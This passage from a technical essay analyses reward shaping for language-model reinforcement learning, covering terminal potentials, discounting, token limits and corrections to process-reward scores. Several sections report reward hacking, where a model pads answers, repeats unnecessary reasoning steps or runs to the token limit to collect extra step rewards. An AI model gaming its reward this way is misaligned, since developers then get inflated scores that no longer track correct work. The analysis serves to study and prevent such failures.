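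Conversely, if every answer has the same total bonus c, we can build the potential as before, by adding up the step rewards from the prompt, but starting from Φ(x) = −c instead of 0. A finished answer y then has potential −c + B(y) = 0.

Since every finished answer has a total of c, the step rewards still to come after a prefix h must add up to c minus the sum so far, whichever answer follows. Φ(h) is the negative of that remainder. Suppose that, in the worked tree, A keeps its reward of 0.6, B keeps its reward of 0.1, and every total must be 0. Both second steps after A must then earn −0.6, and both second steps after B must earn −0.1. The potentials are 0 at the prompt, 0.6 at A, 0.1 at B and 0 at all four answers. Only the outcome reward now distinguishes a correct second step from a wrong one.

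A tree with N nodes has N − 1 step rewards. If L of the nodes are finished answers, requiring them all to have the same total bonus imposes L − 1 equations. That leaves N − L free values, one for the potential of each unfinished prefix. The worked tree has six step rewards, three equations and three free values. If every unfinished prefix has 50,000 possible next tokens, all step rewards are still potential-based, but those with equal totals have only one free value for every 50,000 step rewards.

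Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for general decision processes with γ below 1. Their definition of a potential already requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. In Lemma B.3, they show that for two rewards R and R′ and a constant k, every possible trajectory from a starting state has a return exactly k lower under R′ than under R if and only if R′ is R plus potential-based shaping with Φ = k at every starting state. The only exception is for rewards on transitions the agent can never reach, and a prefix tree has no such transitions.

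Their proof defines the potential of a reachable state as the difference between the returns of a continuation from that state under the two rewards. This difference is the same for every continuation, because adding the same beginning to each one gives a whole trajectory, whose returns under the two rewards must differ by k. There is no further reward after a terminal state under R or R′, so its potential is zero. On a tree with γ = 1, the same comparison gives the remainder described above, with k = −c.

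The constant k in the lemma is the same for all starting states. When a model trains on many prompts, k can differ between prompts without changing the optimal policies, because the model doesn't choose its prompt. For example, the total bonus can be 2 for every answer to one prompt and −5 for every answer to another, and the best answers to each prompt stay the same. A shared constant matters only when comparing answers to different prompts.

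Random transitions allow one more exception. Suppose a model calls a search tool that returns one of two pages with equal probability, and the step reward is +1 for the first page and −1 for the second. The totals differ, but the bonus averages zero whatever the model does, so the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. This exception doesn't apply to a model without tools, because its choice of token determines every transition.

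### One end state, or one for each answer

These results seem to conflict with the 1999 theorem, which states that potential-based rewards preserve the optimal policies. Every step reward on a prefix tree is potential-based, yet most of them don't preserve the optimal policies. The apparent conflict comes from how the decision process represents the end of an answer.

Each finished answer has its own final node in the tree. A potential can take a different value at each of these nodes, so it can reproduce different total bonuses for different answers.

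The same process can also have a single end state that every completed answer leads to, with the outcome reward still on the transition into it. Merging the end states loses no information about rewards, because the last step's reward can still depend on the prefix and the token. But the shared end state has only one potential, Φ(end), so every potential-based reward totals Φ(end) − Φ(x) on every path. A step reward can therefore be potential-based only if its total is the same on every path.

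Merging the worked tree's four answers into a single end node leaves four nodes (the prompt, A, B and the end) and the same six edges. By the count for connected graphs, the step rewards must satisfy 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 equations to have a potential, and these are the equations that make the four totals equal. The original scores violate them because two edges now lead from A to the end, with rewards of 0.3 and 0.8, and Φ(end) − Φ(A) cannot equal both.

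Both halves of the 1999 theorem hold for text generation if all finished answers lead to a shared end state, the single absorbing state that the undiscounted proof requires. Potential-based rewards then preserve which answers are optimal for every outcome reward, while any other step reward changes them for at least one.

How a developer models the end of an answer has no effect on training. The model receives the same step rewards either way, and the same answers are optimal. The only difference is whether the rewards are called "potential-based". Anyone who publishes a method that relies on the theorem therefore has to state what value the potential takes at the end of an answer, because the label is uninformative without it.

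### Non-zero potentials at the end of an episode

Researchers met this problem in robotics and games before they applied shaping to language models. Episodic tasks stop at a goal or after a fixed time, and many can stop in any of several states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example. From one state, an agent can move to goal g₁ for a reward of 0 or to goal g₂ for a reward of 100. The potential is 0 at the starting state, 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. After shaping, the move to g₁ earns 1,000γ and the move to g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong goal whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.10. Without discounting (γ = 1), it earns 1,000 for the wrong goal and 110 for the right one.

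The telescoping sum explains why. The starting term, −Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, but the final term, γᴺΦ(s_N) for an episode of N steps, depends on where the agent's actions lead. To fix this, Grześ sets Φ to zero wherever an episode stops.

Grześ had earlier proposed a different remedy, giving no shaping reward for the final move into the goal. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the same differences in potential can occur one step earlier. In the worked tree, if the second steps get no bonus, both answers through A still get 0.6 and both answers through B get 0.1. A1 again scores higher than B1, although both are correct.

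For the undiscounted case, Grześ also worked out which terminal potentials leave the optimal policies unchanged. The derivation treats the task as a flow problem, in which one unit of flow starts at the initial state and the amount that reaches each goal is the probability that the agent ends there. Shaping adds each goal's potential multiplied by the flow into it, summed over the goals. (The printed derivation drops the term −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.) The agent can raise this sum by steering towards goals with higher potentials, unless all the goals have the same potential C, in which case the sum is always C. On a prefix tree, the flow into a finished answer y is π(y), so the condition is again that every finished answer has the same total bonus, here C − Φ(x).

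This condition is easy to miss because a task with only one goal state satisfies it automatically. Grześ says that Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be zero at goal states when γ = 1 but didn't consider the potential of the goals. An agent takes no actions after reaching a goal, so a rule about rewards for leaving it doesn't restrict Φ there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats the terminal condition as a later qualification to the 1999 theorem. It states the general condition that whatever remains at the end of the telescoping sum must not depend on the agent's actions. In text generation, the remainder is Φ(y) and the actions are the tokens that make up y, so without an explicit condition the remainder depends only on the agent's actions.

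A developer may have a reason to keep non-zero terminal potentials. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider a task where the only reward comes from reaching a goal. With zero terminal potentials, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came, so the return doesn't help the agent find the goal. They therefore keep non-zero terminal potentials and accept that the shaped reward may have the wrong optimum.

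To recover the right optimum, they train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the second receives only the original reward and provides the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy if its algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose. This guarantee depends on the second learner, so it doesn't cover training a single language model on R + F. Single-model training still requires choosing whether all wrong answers get the same total bonus. If they do, all answers with an outcome reward of 0 have the same return. Otherwise, some of them can have higher returns than others, and the conditions above determine whether one of them can become optimal.

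### When two rewards count as equivalent

The terminal condition also matters for claims that two rewards are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without first training a separate reward model. Their definition of equivalent rewards (Definition 1) sets no condition on finished answers, so all token rewards on a tree are equivalent under it. They then cite the 1999 result that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.

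Taken literally, that claim is false. The worked tree's outcome reward is equivalent under Definition 1 to the same reward plus three times the step rewards, but the correct answers are optimal under the first and A2 is optimal under the second.

Two rewards that satisfy Definition 1 can also predict different human preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's total reward minus the second's. Under the outcome reward alone, B1's total is 1 higher than A2's, so the model predicts that people prefer B1 73% of the time. With the step rewards added at w = 1, the difference is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, and the prediction falls to 52%.

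Their Theorem 1 supplies the missing condition. It states that any reward in this preference model can be rewritten, without changing the preferences, as

β log π(a | s) − β log π_ref(a | s)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the one from which training starts, and β is a positive constant. The rewriting adds V*(next) − V*(current) to the original reward, where V* is the value of the best continuation under their objective, which also includes a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Because V* is zero at every finished answer, the total for every answer to a prompt x changes by the same amount, −V*(x), and this amount cancels whenever someone compares two answers to that prompt. The theorem is sound, and adding its condition to Definition 1 would repair the definition. Two rewards would then be equivalent exactly when their totals differ by one constant for each prompt, and a reward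 for correct answers would no longer be equivalent to a reward for wrong ones.

Rafailov and colleagues' use of the potential meets this condition. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the reward that the logits imply. Rafailov and colleagues identify this number, which can be chosen freely, with Φ. A finished answer has no next token, and therefore no logits to shift, so its potential stays at zero. The model has one free number for each unfinished prefix, as many as a step reward with equal totals has.

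## Discounting, answer length and cut-off answers

The equal-totals condition assumes that later rewards count in full. With a discount factor γ below 1, an answer's length affects its return even without step rewards. Length also affects the return in undiscounted training if the shaping term has its own γ, or if every step earns the same bonus.

### Discounting the outcome reward

A correct answer of T tokens earns its outcome reward of 1 on the last token, so its discounted value at the prompt is γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.99, this value is 0.135 for a correct answer of 200 tokens and about 0.00004 for one of 1,000 tokens. A wrong answer has a value of 0 at any length. For a single prompt, discounting never makes a wrong answer optimal, but it leaves only the shortest correct answers optimal. Relative to the undiscounted outcome reward, discounting therefore satisfies safe inclusion but not full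 invariance.

This protection depends on the outcome reward being exactly 1 or 0. If a model of human preferences gives a thorough answer 1 and a terse one 0.8, the terse answer has the higher discounted return at γ = 0.99 if it is at least 23 tokens shorter.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, and using a lower value to control length remains largely unexplored. One exception is *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025), which considers a limited set of policies because a real network can't produce every possible distribution over answers. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems with 1,000 tokens each and another solves 60% with 200 tokens each. Their discounted returns are 0.9γ^1000 and 0.6γ^200. At γ = 0.999 the shorter policy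 has the higher return (0.49 versus 0.33), while at γ = 0.9999 the more accurate one does (0.81 versus 0.59). The returns are equal at about γ = 0.9995.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists for any finite set of policies. Above it, with an outcome reward of 1 or 0, every optimal policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest correct answers on average. Their formula also includes the converse, that every such policy is optimal, but this is false. A policy that always writes correct answers of 100 tokens has the same average length as one that writes correct answers of 50 or 150 tokens with equal probability, but at γ = 0.99 their expected returns are 0.37 and 0.41. The theorem doesn't cover the length of wrong answers, which return 0 at any length.

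In their experiments, the reward for a correct answer was γ^K, where K counts only the reasoning tokens. They did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They trained four open models with GRPO. They also penalized moving too far from a periodically updated reference model, because a fast change could teach the model to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The results below include harder competition problems from MATH, AIME 2025 and Olympiad.

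| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

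Across all twelve combinations of model and test, answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve, by at most 1.2 points. It stayed this stable partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only values of γ whose runs matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. Among those runs, they reported the one with the shortest answers. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for these models, and that developers have to search for it. In a separate series of runs with Qwen3 1.7B, smaller values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

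Discounting has the same effect on agents, for which a step is a whole turn, such as a tool call. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward by one turn, which multiplies each of those rewards by γ. At γ = 0.95, ten wasted turns cut the later rewards by 40%. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened the agents' trajectories at all three task difficulty levels.

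### When shaping and training use different discount factors

The shaping term γΦ(next) − Φ(current) contains a discount factor too, and the potentials cancel only if it equals the one used in training. A developer who takes the 1999 formula with γ = 0.99 and adds it to an undiscounted language-model recipe breaks this condition. For an answer of T steps, the shaping rewards then add up to

[γΦ(h₁) − Φ(x)] + [γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + [γΦ(y) − Φ(h_(T−1))]

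Each unfinished prefix after the prompt appears twice, once as γΦ(h_t) and once as −Φ(h_t), which leaves −(1 − γ)Φ(h_t). If the potential is zero at the finished answer, the total bonus is

B(y) = −Φ(x) − (1 − γ)[Φ(h₁) + Φ(h₂) + … + Φ(h_(T−1))]

The first term is the same for every answer to the prompt. The rest depends on the answer's length and the prefixes it passes through, so a terminal potential of zero no longer makes the totals equal.

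Suppose γ = 0.99 in the shaping term, returns are undiscounted, and Φ = 0.5 at every unfinished prefix, including the prompt. Every step except the last then has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, and the last has −0.5. These rewards total −1.5 for an answer of 201 steps and −5.5 for one of 1,001 steps. If the short answer is wrong and the long one is correct, their returns are −1.5 and 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, so the wrong answer's return is higher by 3. In this example, any wrong answer that is more than 200 steps shorter than a correct one has a higher return, even though the constant potential contains no information about answer quality. With matching discount factors, this potential would only subtract 0.5 from every return.

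A more informative potential can make the error worse. Suppose Φ estimates the probability that the answer will be correct, and two answers each have 1,001 steps. At every prefix after the prompt, Φ is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. The leftover is then −9 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. Even with the outcome reward included, the wrong answer's total is 7 higher, although the answers are equally long and Φ is higher for the correct one.

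Negative potentials reverse the sign, so extra steps earn a reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, derive the same leftover for agents navigating a small grid. Their potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at its starting distance until the limit of 324 steps would collect an undiscounted leftover of 3.24, while a successful episode of 20 steps collects about 0.1. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1. They also trained their agents with γ = 0.99, so the leftover did not change the objective.

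In the opposite case, the shaping term is Φ(next) − Φ(current), without a discount factor, and training discounts with γ < 1. With a terminal potential of zero, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

−Φ(x) + (1 − γ)[Φ(h₁) + γΦ(h₂) + … + γ^(T−2)Φ(h_(T−1))]

The leftover is now positive for positive potentials. If Φ is again 0.5 everywhere, the sum is −0.5γ^(T−1), which is −0.067 for 201 steps and −0.00002 for 1,001 steps. Longer wrong answers now score higher than shorter ones, because the final loss of 0.5 comes later and is discounted more.

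For positive potentials, this leftover cannot exceed the largest potential, whereas the leftover in undiscounted training grows with every step. But discounting also shrinks the outcome reward. Suppose two answers each have 201 steps, and a process reward model wrongly gives the prefixes of the wrong answer a potential of 0.9 and those of the correct one 0.1. The leftover is 0.78 for the wrong answer and 0.09 for the correct one. The discounted outcome reward adds only 0.13 to the correct answer, so the wrong answer gets a higher total reward, 0.78 compared with 0.22.

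### A flat bonus for every step

A bonus of c for every step gives an answer of T steps a total bonus of cT. With an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one if it is more than 1,000 steps longer at c = 0.001, or more than 1,000 steps shorter at c = −0.001. If answers have at most H steps, their total bonuses differ by at most |c|(H − 1), so the spread test guarantees safe inclusion when |c| is below 1/(H − 1), which is about 0.00024 for a limit of 4,096 tokens. Even below this threshold, a positive c leaves only the longest correct answers optimal, and a negative c leaves only the shortest.

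Discounting and a small penalty per token, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as equivalent, nearly agree for correct answers, since γ^K is close to 1 − (1 − γ)K when (1 − γ)K is small. They differ for wrong answers, whose return stays at 0 under discounting but falls with every token under a penalty. On a problem the model can't solve, the penalty makes it optimal for the model to end its answer immediately, whereas discounting has no effect.

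Unequal step scores can also have this effect. If a process reward model gives most steps a positive score, another step usually raises the sum. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses can favour delayed endings. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a language model can reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary reasoning steps.

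Averaging the scores removes the automatic gain from length. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, so does their average, so the spread is at most 1 for any number of steps. With an outcome gap of 1, any weight below 1 is then safe. For the sum of 20 such scores, the limit is 0.05.

Padding can still raise an average. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the model adds five trivial steps that score 0.9 each. The sum rises from 2.1 to 6.6 and the average from 0.70 to 0.83, although the weak step is still there. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* found that dividing by length, or penalizing length, could still favour repetitive answers over correct solutions.

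A flat term can also come from the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of the answers it compares. If the algorithm subtracts a positive baseline b at every step, an answer of T steps loses bT. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that, with one such baseline, answers with more steps lost more and the model moved towards single-step answers.

*Cliff* (2026) examines how to give a wrong answer partial credit without letting a long one earn more than a correct answer. Its method can give each token before the first mistake a fraction λ of the credit given to each token in a correct answer. If correct answers have 300 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000 tokens before its mistake, then λ = 0.4 gives the wrong answer as much credit as 400 tokens of a correct answer. The wrong answer earns less than a correct one if λ is smaller than the length of a correct answer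 divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in practice. The main experiments used λ = 0, which also removes any gain from lengthening the part of a wrong answer before its mistake. According to *Cliff*, such a gain isn't harmful in itself, because the extra tokens may be real progress.

The choice of unit matters for all these terms. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) points out that a longer answer may contain fewer reasoning steps than a shorter one, so a penalty per step and a penalty per token can rank two answers differently. It penalizes steps because a direct token penalty can lead the model to stop reasoning altogether late in training. It counts each paragraph as a step. If the penalty depended only on this count, a model could lower it by merging paragraphs without writing less.

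### Answers that stop at a token limit

Undiscounted training needs answers that end. If an answer could go on forever, a bonus of 0.001 per token would add up without limit, and the telescoping sum would have no final potential. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that generation ends with probability 1, and says this holds whenever the end token has a positive probability at every step. A positive probability isn't quite enough, because if the probability of ending is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of all texts never end. Klassen's condition must hold for every policy, even one that never writes the end token, so it is met only when there is a maximum length.

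A maximum length adds another kind of leaf to the prefix tree, because a prefix cut off at the limit has no successors, just like a finished answer. With γ = 1 in both shaping and training, its total bonus is Φ(cut-off prefix) − Φ(x). If the developer sets the potential to zero only after an end token, the Φ(cut-off prefix) term remains.

Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5 and an answer reaches the limit at a prefix with a potential of 0.7. The cut-off answer returns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, a finished wrong answer returns −0.5, and a finished correct answer returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On a problem it can't solve, a model therefore gets the highest return by writing promising text until it reaches the limit. If the developer gives the shaping rewards a weight above about 1.43, the cut-off answer returns more than the correct one.

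Grześ's zero-potential rule also applies to cut-off answers. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms this for episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Under the rule, a state where one trajectory is cut off keeps its usual potential in trajectories that continue, which is useful when the limit changes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gradually relaxes a target length during training and gives no reward to answers beyond it. If generation also stops at the target, a prefix can be a leaf early in training and an ordinary node later.

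The leftover potential is easier to overlook in discounted tasks, because discounting shrinks it. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives it as γ^H Φ(s_H) for a limit of H steps and notes that the shaped and original returns are then different objectives. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid tasks, γ^324 is about 0.04, so at most 4% of the potential remains, whereas all of it would remain without discounting. Some algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts future rewards, and use its estimate in place of the rewards after the cut-off. An accurate estimate of the shaped return includes −Φ for the last prefix, which cancels the leftover. GRPO has no critic, so the potential of the last prefix has to be set to zero.

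Cut-off answers can be common. *PAEC* (2026) limited training answers to 3,072 tokens and reports that about a tenth hit the limit at the start of training. The verifier cannot reliably reward such an answer, even if its reasoning was useful. In a test with a limit of 32,000 tokens, *GlyphBench* (2026) found that 22.6% of a model's answers hit the limit before reinforcement learning and 6.5% afterwards. A non-zero potential at the limit would therefore affect a sizeable share of answers, most of which would have no outcome reward to offset it.

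### Predicted length as a potential

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate, after every token, how much text remains. For a prefix with n tokens left, the target is −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.997, that is −0.03 for 10 remaining tokens and −0.95 for 1,000. They used the network to steer already trained models towards shorter or longer text. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model steered to answers of about 200 tokens solved 63% of the problems, compared with 6% when a hard limit produced the same average length.

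In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also propose using these estimates as a potential for reinforcement learning, though they did not train a model this way. A token that brings the end closer would earn a positive reward. They set three conditions: the potential is zero at the end token, the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor, and the network stays frozen during training. An explicit rule must set the potential to zero at the end token, because the network's output lies strictly between −1 and 0. With that rule and matching discount factors, every finished answer has the same shaping total, −Φ(x), and the potential passes the test.

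The second condition is harder to meet in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with γ = 0.997 or 0.9998, while most language-model training doesn't discount. An accurate value V satisfies V(h) = −(1 − γ) + γV(next) on average, so the shaping reward γV(next) − V(h) averages 1 − γ per token. In undiscounted training, this bonus adds up with length, so a potential designed to reward progress towards the end would instead reward longer answers. Over 1,000 tokens, the bonus is about 3 at γ = 0.997, three times the reward for a correct answer, and about 0.2 at γ = 0.9998.

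Training with γ = 0.997 as well would remove this bonus, but a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would then have a discounted value of only 0.05 at the prompt. Shaping would preserve this discounted objective, which favours short answers. A developer who cares only about correctness can keep training undiscounted and use Φ(next) − Φ(current) as the shaping term. The discount factor that defined the network's targets doesn't have to match the one used in training, because any function of the prefix can serve as a potential.

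The rule for the end token doesn't cover answers cut off at the token limit. If the estimate at the cut-off prefix is −0.6, this undiscounted shaping term gives the cut-off answer 0.6 less reward than every finished answer with the same outcome reward. The model would get more reward for finishing with a wrong answer than for running out of tokens. Some developers may want that incentive, but it changes the objective. Setting the potential to zero at the limit removes the incentive.

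## Making the totals equal: corrections to process rewards and their measured effect

A process reward model scores steps one at a time, so nothing makes the totals of different answers equal. In the worked tree, the wrong answer A2 has a total bonus of 1.4, while the correct answer B1 has 0.5. Researchers have proposed several corrections to the scores before training. Some make all the totals equal, while others let them differ but limit the harm. The examples use γ = 1 unless they give another value.

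### Taking the bonus back at the last step

The most direct correction pays the step rewards as usual and subtracts them all at the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced it for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Every step except the last keeps its reward, and the last step of an answer with T steps earns

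−(F₀ + F₁ + … + F_(T−2)) = −Φ(h_(T−1))

where Φ is the running total, starting from 0 at the prompt. Every finished answer then has a total of zero, as under Grześ's rule.

In the worked tree, this produces the zero-total rewards derived earlier, −0.6 for both second steps after A and −0.1 for both after B. The second steps lose their own scores, but this matters little because the outcome reward arrives at the same step. Keeping the last step's score would require changing a reward earlier in the answer to compensate.

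Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, see an advantage in cancelling the bonuses only at the last step, because the agent follows them for a while before it learns that they add nothing to the total. The drawback is that the last step can receive a large negative reward. If a process reward model gives each step of a 20-step answer 0.8, the last step earns −15.2 to cancel the other 19 scores, compared with an outcome reward of 1, and the agent may at first learn that the ends of answers are bad. To avoid this, they subtract a running average of past scores from every step but the last, then cancel only what remains. If that average is 0.8, the final deduction in this example is zero.

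With discounting, the amount subtracted to cancel an earlier reward has to grow with the delay, and in long answers it becomes as large as the discounted potentials. Forbes and colleagues therefore generalized the method so that the subtraction can come sooner. Their Generalized Reward Matching specifies what share of each step's reward to subtract at each step. The shares for each reward must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the reward is given. One version subtracts every reward after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, canceling a reward of 1 requires subtracting at most 1.11. If the delay is zero, each reward cancels immediately and no shaping is left.

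### Subtracting the answer's average score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted this method to process reward models. They subtract the answer's mean step reward from each of its steps:

F′_t = F_t − (F₀ + F₁ + … + F_(T−1))/T

The corrected rewards always add up to zero because the method subtracts the answer's mean step reward from each step. In terms of matching, this offsets each reward with equal deductions across all the answer's steps, including those before the reward, so the method drops the second condition. In the worked tree, the mean is 0.45 for A1, 0.7 for A2, 0.25 for B1 and 0.1 for B2.

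| Answer | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| A2 (wrong) | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| B1 (correct) | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| B2 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second steps after A still have different rewards, which would be impossible with a true step reward and equal totals. This works only because step A gets +0.15 if A1 follows and −0.10 if A2 follows, so its reward depends on something the model has not yet written.

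This isn't a problem for an algorithm that credits every token with the return of the whole answer, since that return is R(y). But for such an algorithm, the correction also removes all influence of the process scores. To use those scores, an algorithm has to treat steps differently from one another, usually by crediting each step with its reward-to-go. That is normally sound because a step can't change earlier rewards, but with this correction it can.

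At prefix A, with weight w on the process scores, the reward-to-go is 1 − 0.15w for the correct ending, A1, and 0.10w for the wrong one, A2. The two are equal at w = 4, and above that the reward-to-go favours A2. It leaves out the first step's reward, which is 0.25w higher when A1 follows and cancels the difference in the later process scores.

The same calculation works for longer answers. Suppose the answers under comparison all have T steps. Let S be the sum of the original scores for the first k steps and C the sum for the rest. The corrected rewards for the remaining steps add up to

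C − (T − k)(S + C)/T = (k/T)C − ((T − k)/T)S

S no longer changes after step k, so the comparison between continuations' rewards-to-go depends on (k/T)C, a fraction k/T of the original scores still to come. At the prompt, that fraction is zero. After the first of two steps it is one half, so the correction raises the threshold at prefix A from w = 2 to w = 4. Before the last of 20 steps it is 95%, so the correction has almost no effect. If a process reward model labels steps +1 or −1 and wrongly prefers an incorrect final step there, that step gains 1.9w from the labels and loses 1 from the outcome, so it scores higher than the correct step for any w above about 0.53.

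Taking back the process reward at the last step avoids this problem. Both continuations of A lose 0.6w, so A1 stays ahead of A2 by exactly 1 at every weight.

### Changing only the rewards that change the ranking

The first two corrections are safe for every outcome reward, but a developer with a fixed verifier needs them to be safe for only one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows the totals to differ. It requires that, in every state, all actions that were optimal under the original reward have equal shaped values and every other action have a lower one. These are the conditions for full invariance under one fixed R, applied at each step.

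Their method, ADOPS, computes a margin for each step:

m = V(h) − Q(h, a) + V_I(h) − V_I(h·a) − F(h, a)

V(h) is the best expected outcome reward after prefix h, and Q(h, a) is the best after taking step a from h. V_I is the largest sum of step rewards still available to a policy that stays outcome-optimal. The margin m is positive if step a falls short of the best outcome-optimal choice once step rewards are counted, and negative if it exceeds that choice. For an outcome-optimal step, ADOPS adds m if m is positive. For any other step, it adds m − ε if that is negative, where ε is a tiny positive number. It leaves all other rewards unchanged.

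At w = 3 in the worked tree, the wrong answer A2 is optimal without a correction, with a return of 4.2 compared with 3.7 for A1. The largest sum of step rewards on a correct answer is 2.7 from the prompt, 0.9 from A and 1.2 from B. ADOPS makes two changes:

- Step B has a margin of 2.7 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.2, so its reward rises from 0.3 to 1.5.
- The final step of A2 has a margin of 1 + 0.9 − 2.4 = −0.5, so its reward falls from 2.4 to 1.9 − ε.

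The returns become 3.7 for A1, 3.7 − ε for A2, 3.7 for B1 and 1.8 for B2. Only the two correct answers are now optimal, although the total bonuses still range from 1.8 to almost 3.7.

In this example, a policy that always writes A2 is never correct, yet its return is only ε below the maximum, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum could end there. With equal totals, A2's return would still be a full point below the maximum. ADOPS also requires knowing which steps are optimal. In general decision processes, it relies on critics for this, so its guarantee depends on how accurate their predictions are.

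Forbes and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because equal totals had slowed learning. They tested ADOPS in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely finds a reward without an exploration bonus. Subtracting the bonus at the end, subtracting it after a delay, and fading it to zero with the method of Behboudian and colleagues all preserve the optimum, but only ADOPS did better than the uncorrected bonus.

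For language models, the 2026 version replaces the critics with complete answers, whose outcome and process scores are known. It raises a correct answer's rewards until their total matches the highest process total that any correct answer achieves from the same prefix, or zero if that highest total is negative. It lowers a wrong answer's rewards until its return is below that of the best correct answer. A developer has to work backwards from the last step and include the corrections already made. Otherwise the method makes up the same shortfall at several steps, and some correct answers end up with higher totals than others.

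### Delta and Clip

Language-model researchers arrived at two further corrections from the practical problem of padded answers. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* calls them Delta and Clip. Let r_k be the process reward model's score for step k of an answer with K steps. Under Delta:

- each step before step K − 1 earns r_k − r_(k+1)
- step K − 1 earns r_(K−1)
- step K earns 0, because the outcome reward already covers it.

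The sum telescopes:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁

The total bonus is therefore the score of the first step. Extra steps can't raise it, but it still differs between answers that begin differently. In the worked tree, both answers through A have a total bonus of 0.6 and both through B have 0.1. A1 has a higher return than B1 at every positive weight, so full invariance fails.

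Safe inclusion fails only if the best-scoring first steps lead to no correct answer and the weight is large. If A1 were also wrong, the answers through A would return 0.6w and B1 would return 1 + 0.1w, so the wrong answers would have the higher return above w = 2. With scores between 0 and 1, the process-reward totals can't differ by more than w, so the spread test guarantees safe inclusion for every weight below 1, however many steps the answers have. The published experiments used a coefficient of 5 for the outcome reward and 1 for the process scores, which corresponds to w = 0.2. Delta therefore satisfied safe inclusion in those experiments, leaving aside their penalty for moving away from the starting model.

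With Delta, as with mean subtraction, a step's reward depends on later scores, since the reward for step k depends on the score of step k + 1. The process rewards from step k onward sum to r_k. Training with reward-to-go therefore favors high-scoring steps in the middle of an answer, even though their scores cancel out of the total. At w = 0.2 this effect is too weak to outweigh the outcome reward.

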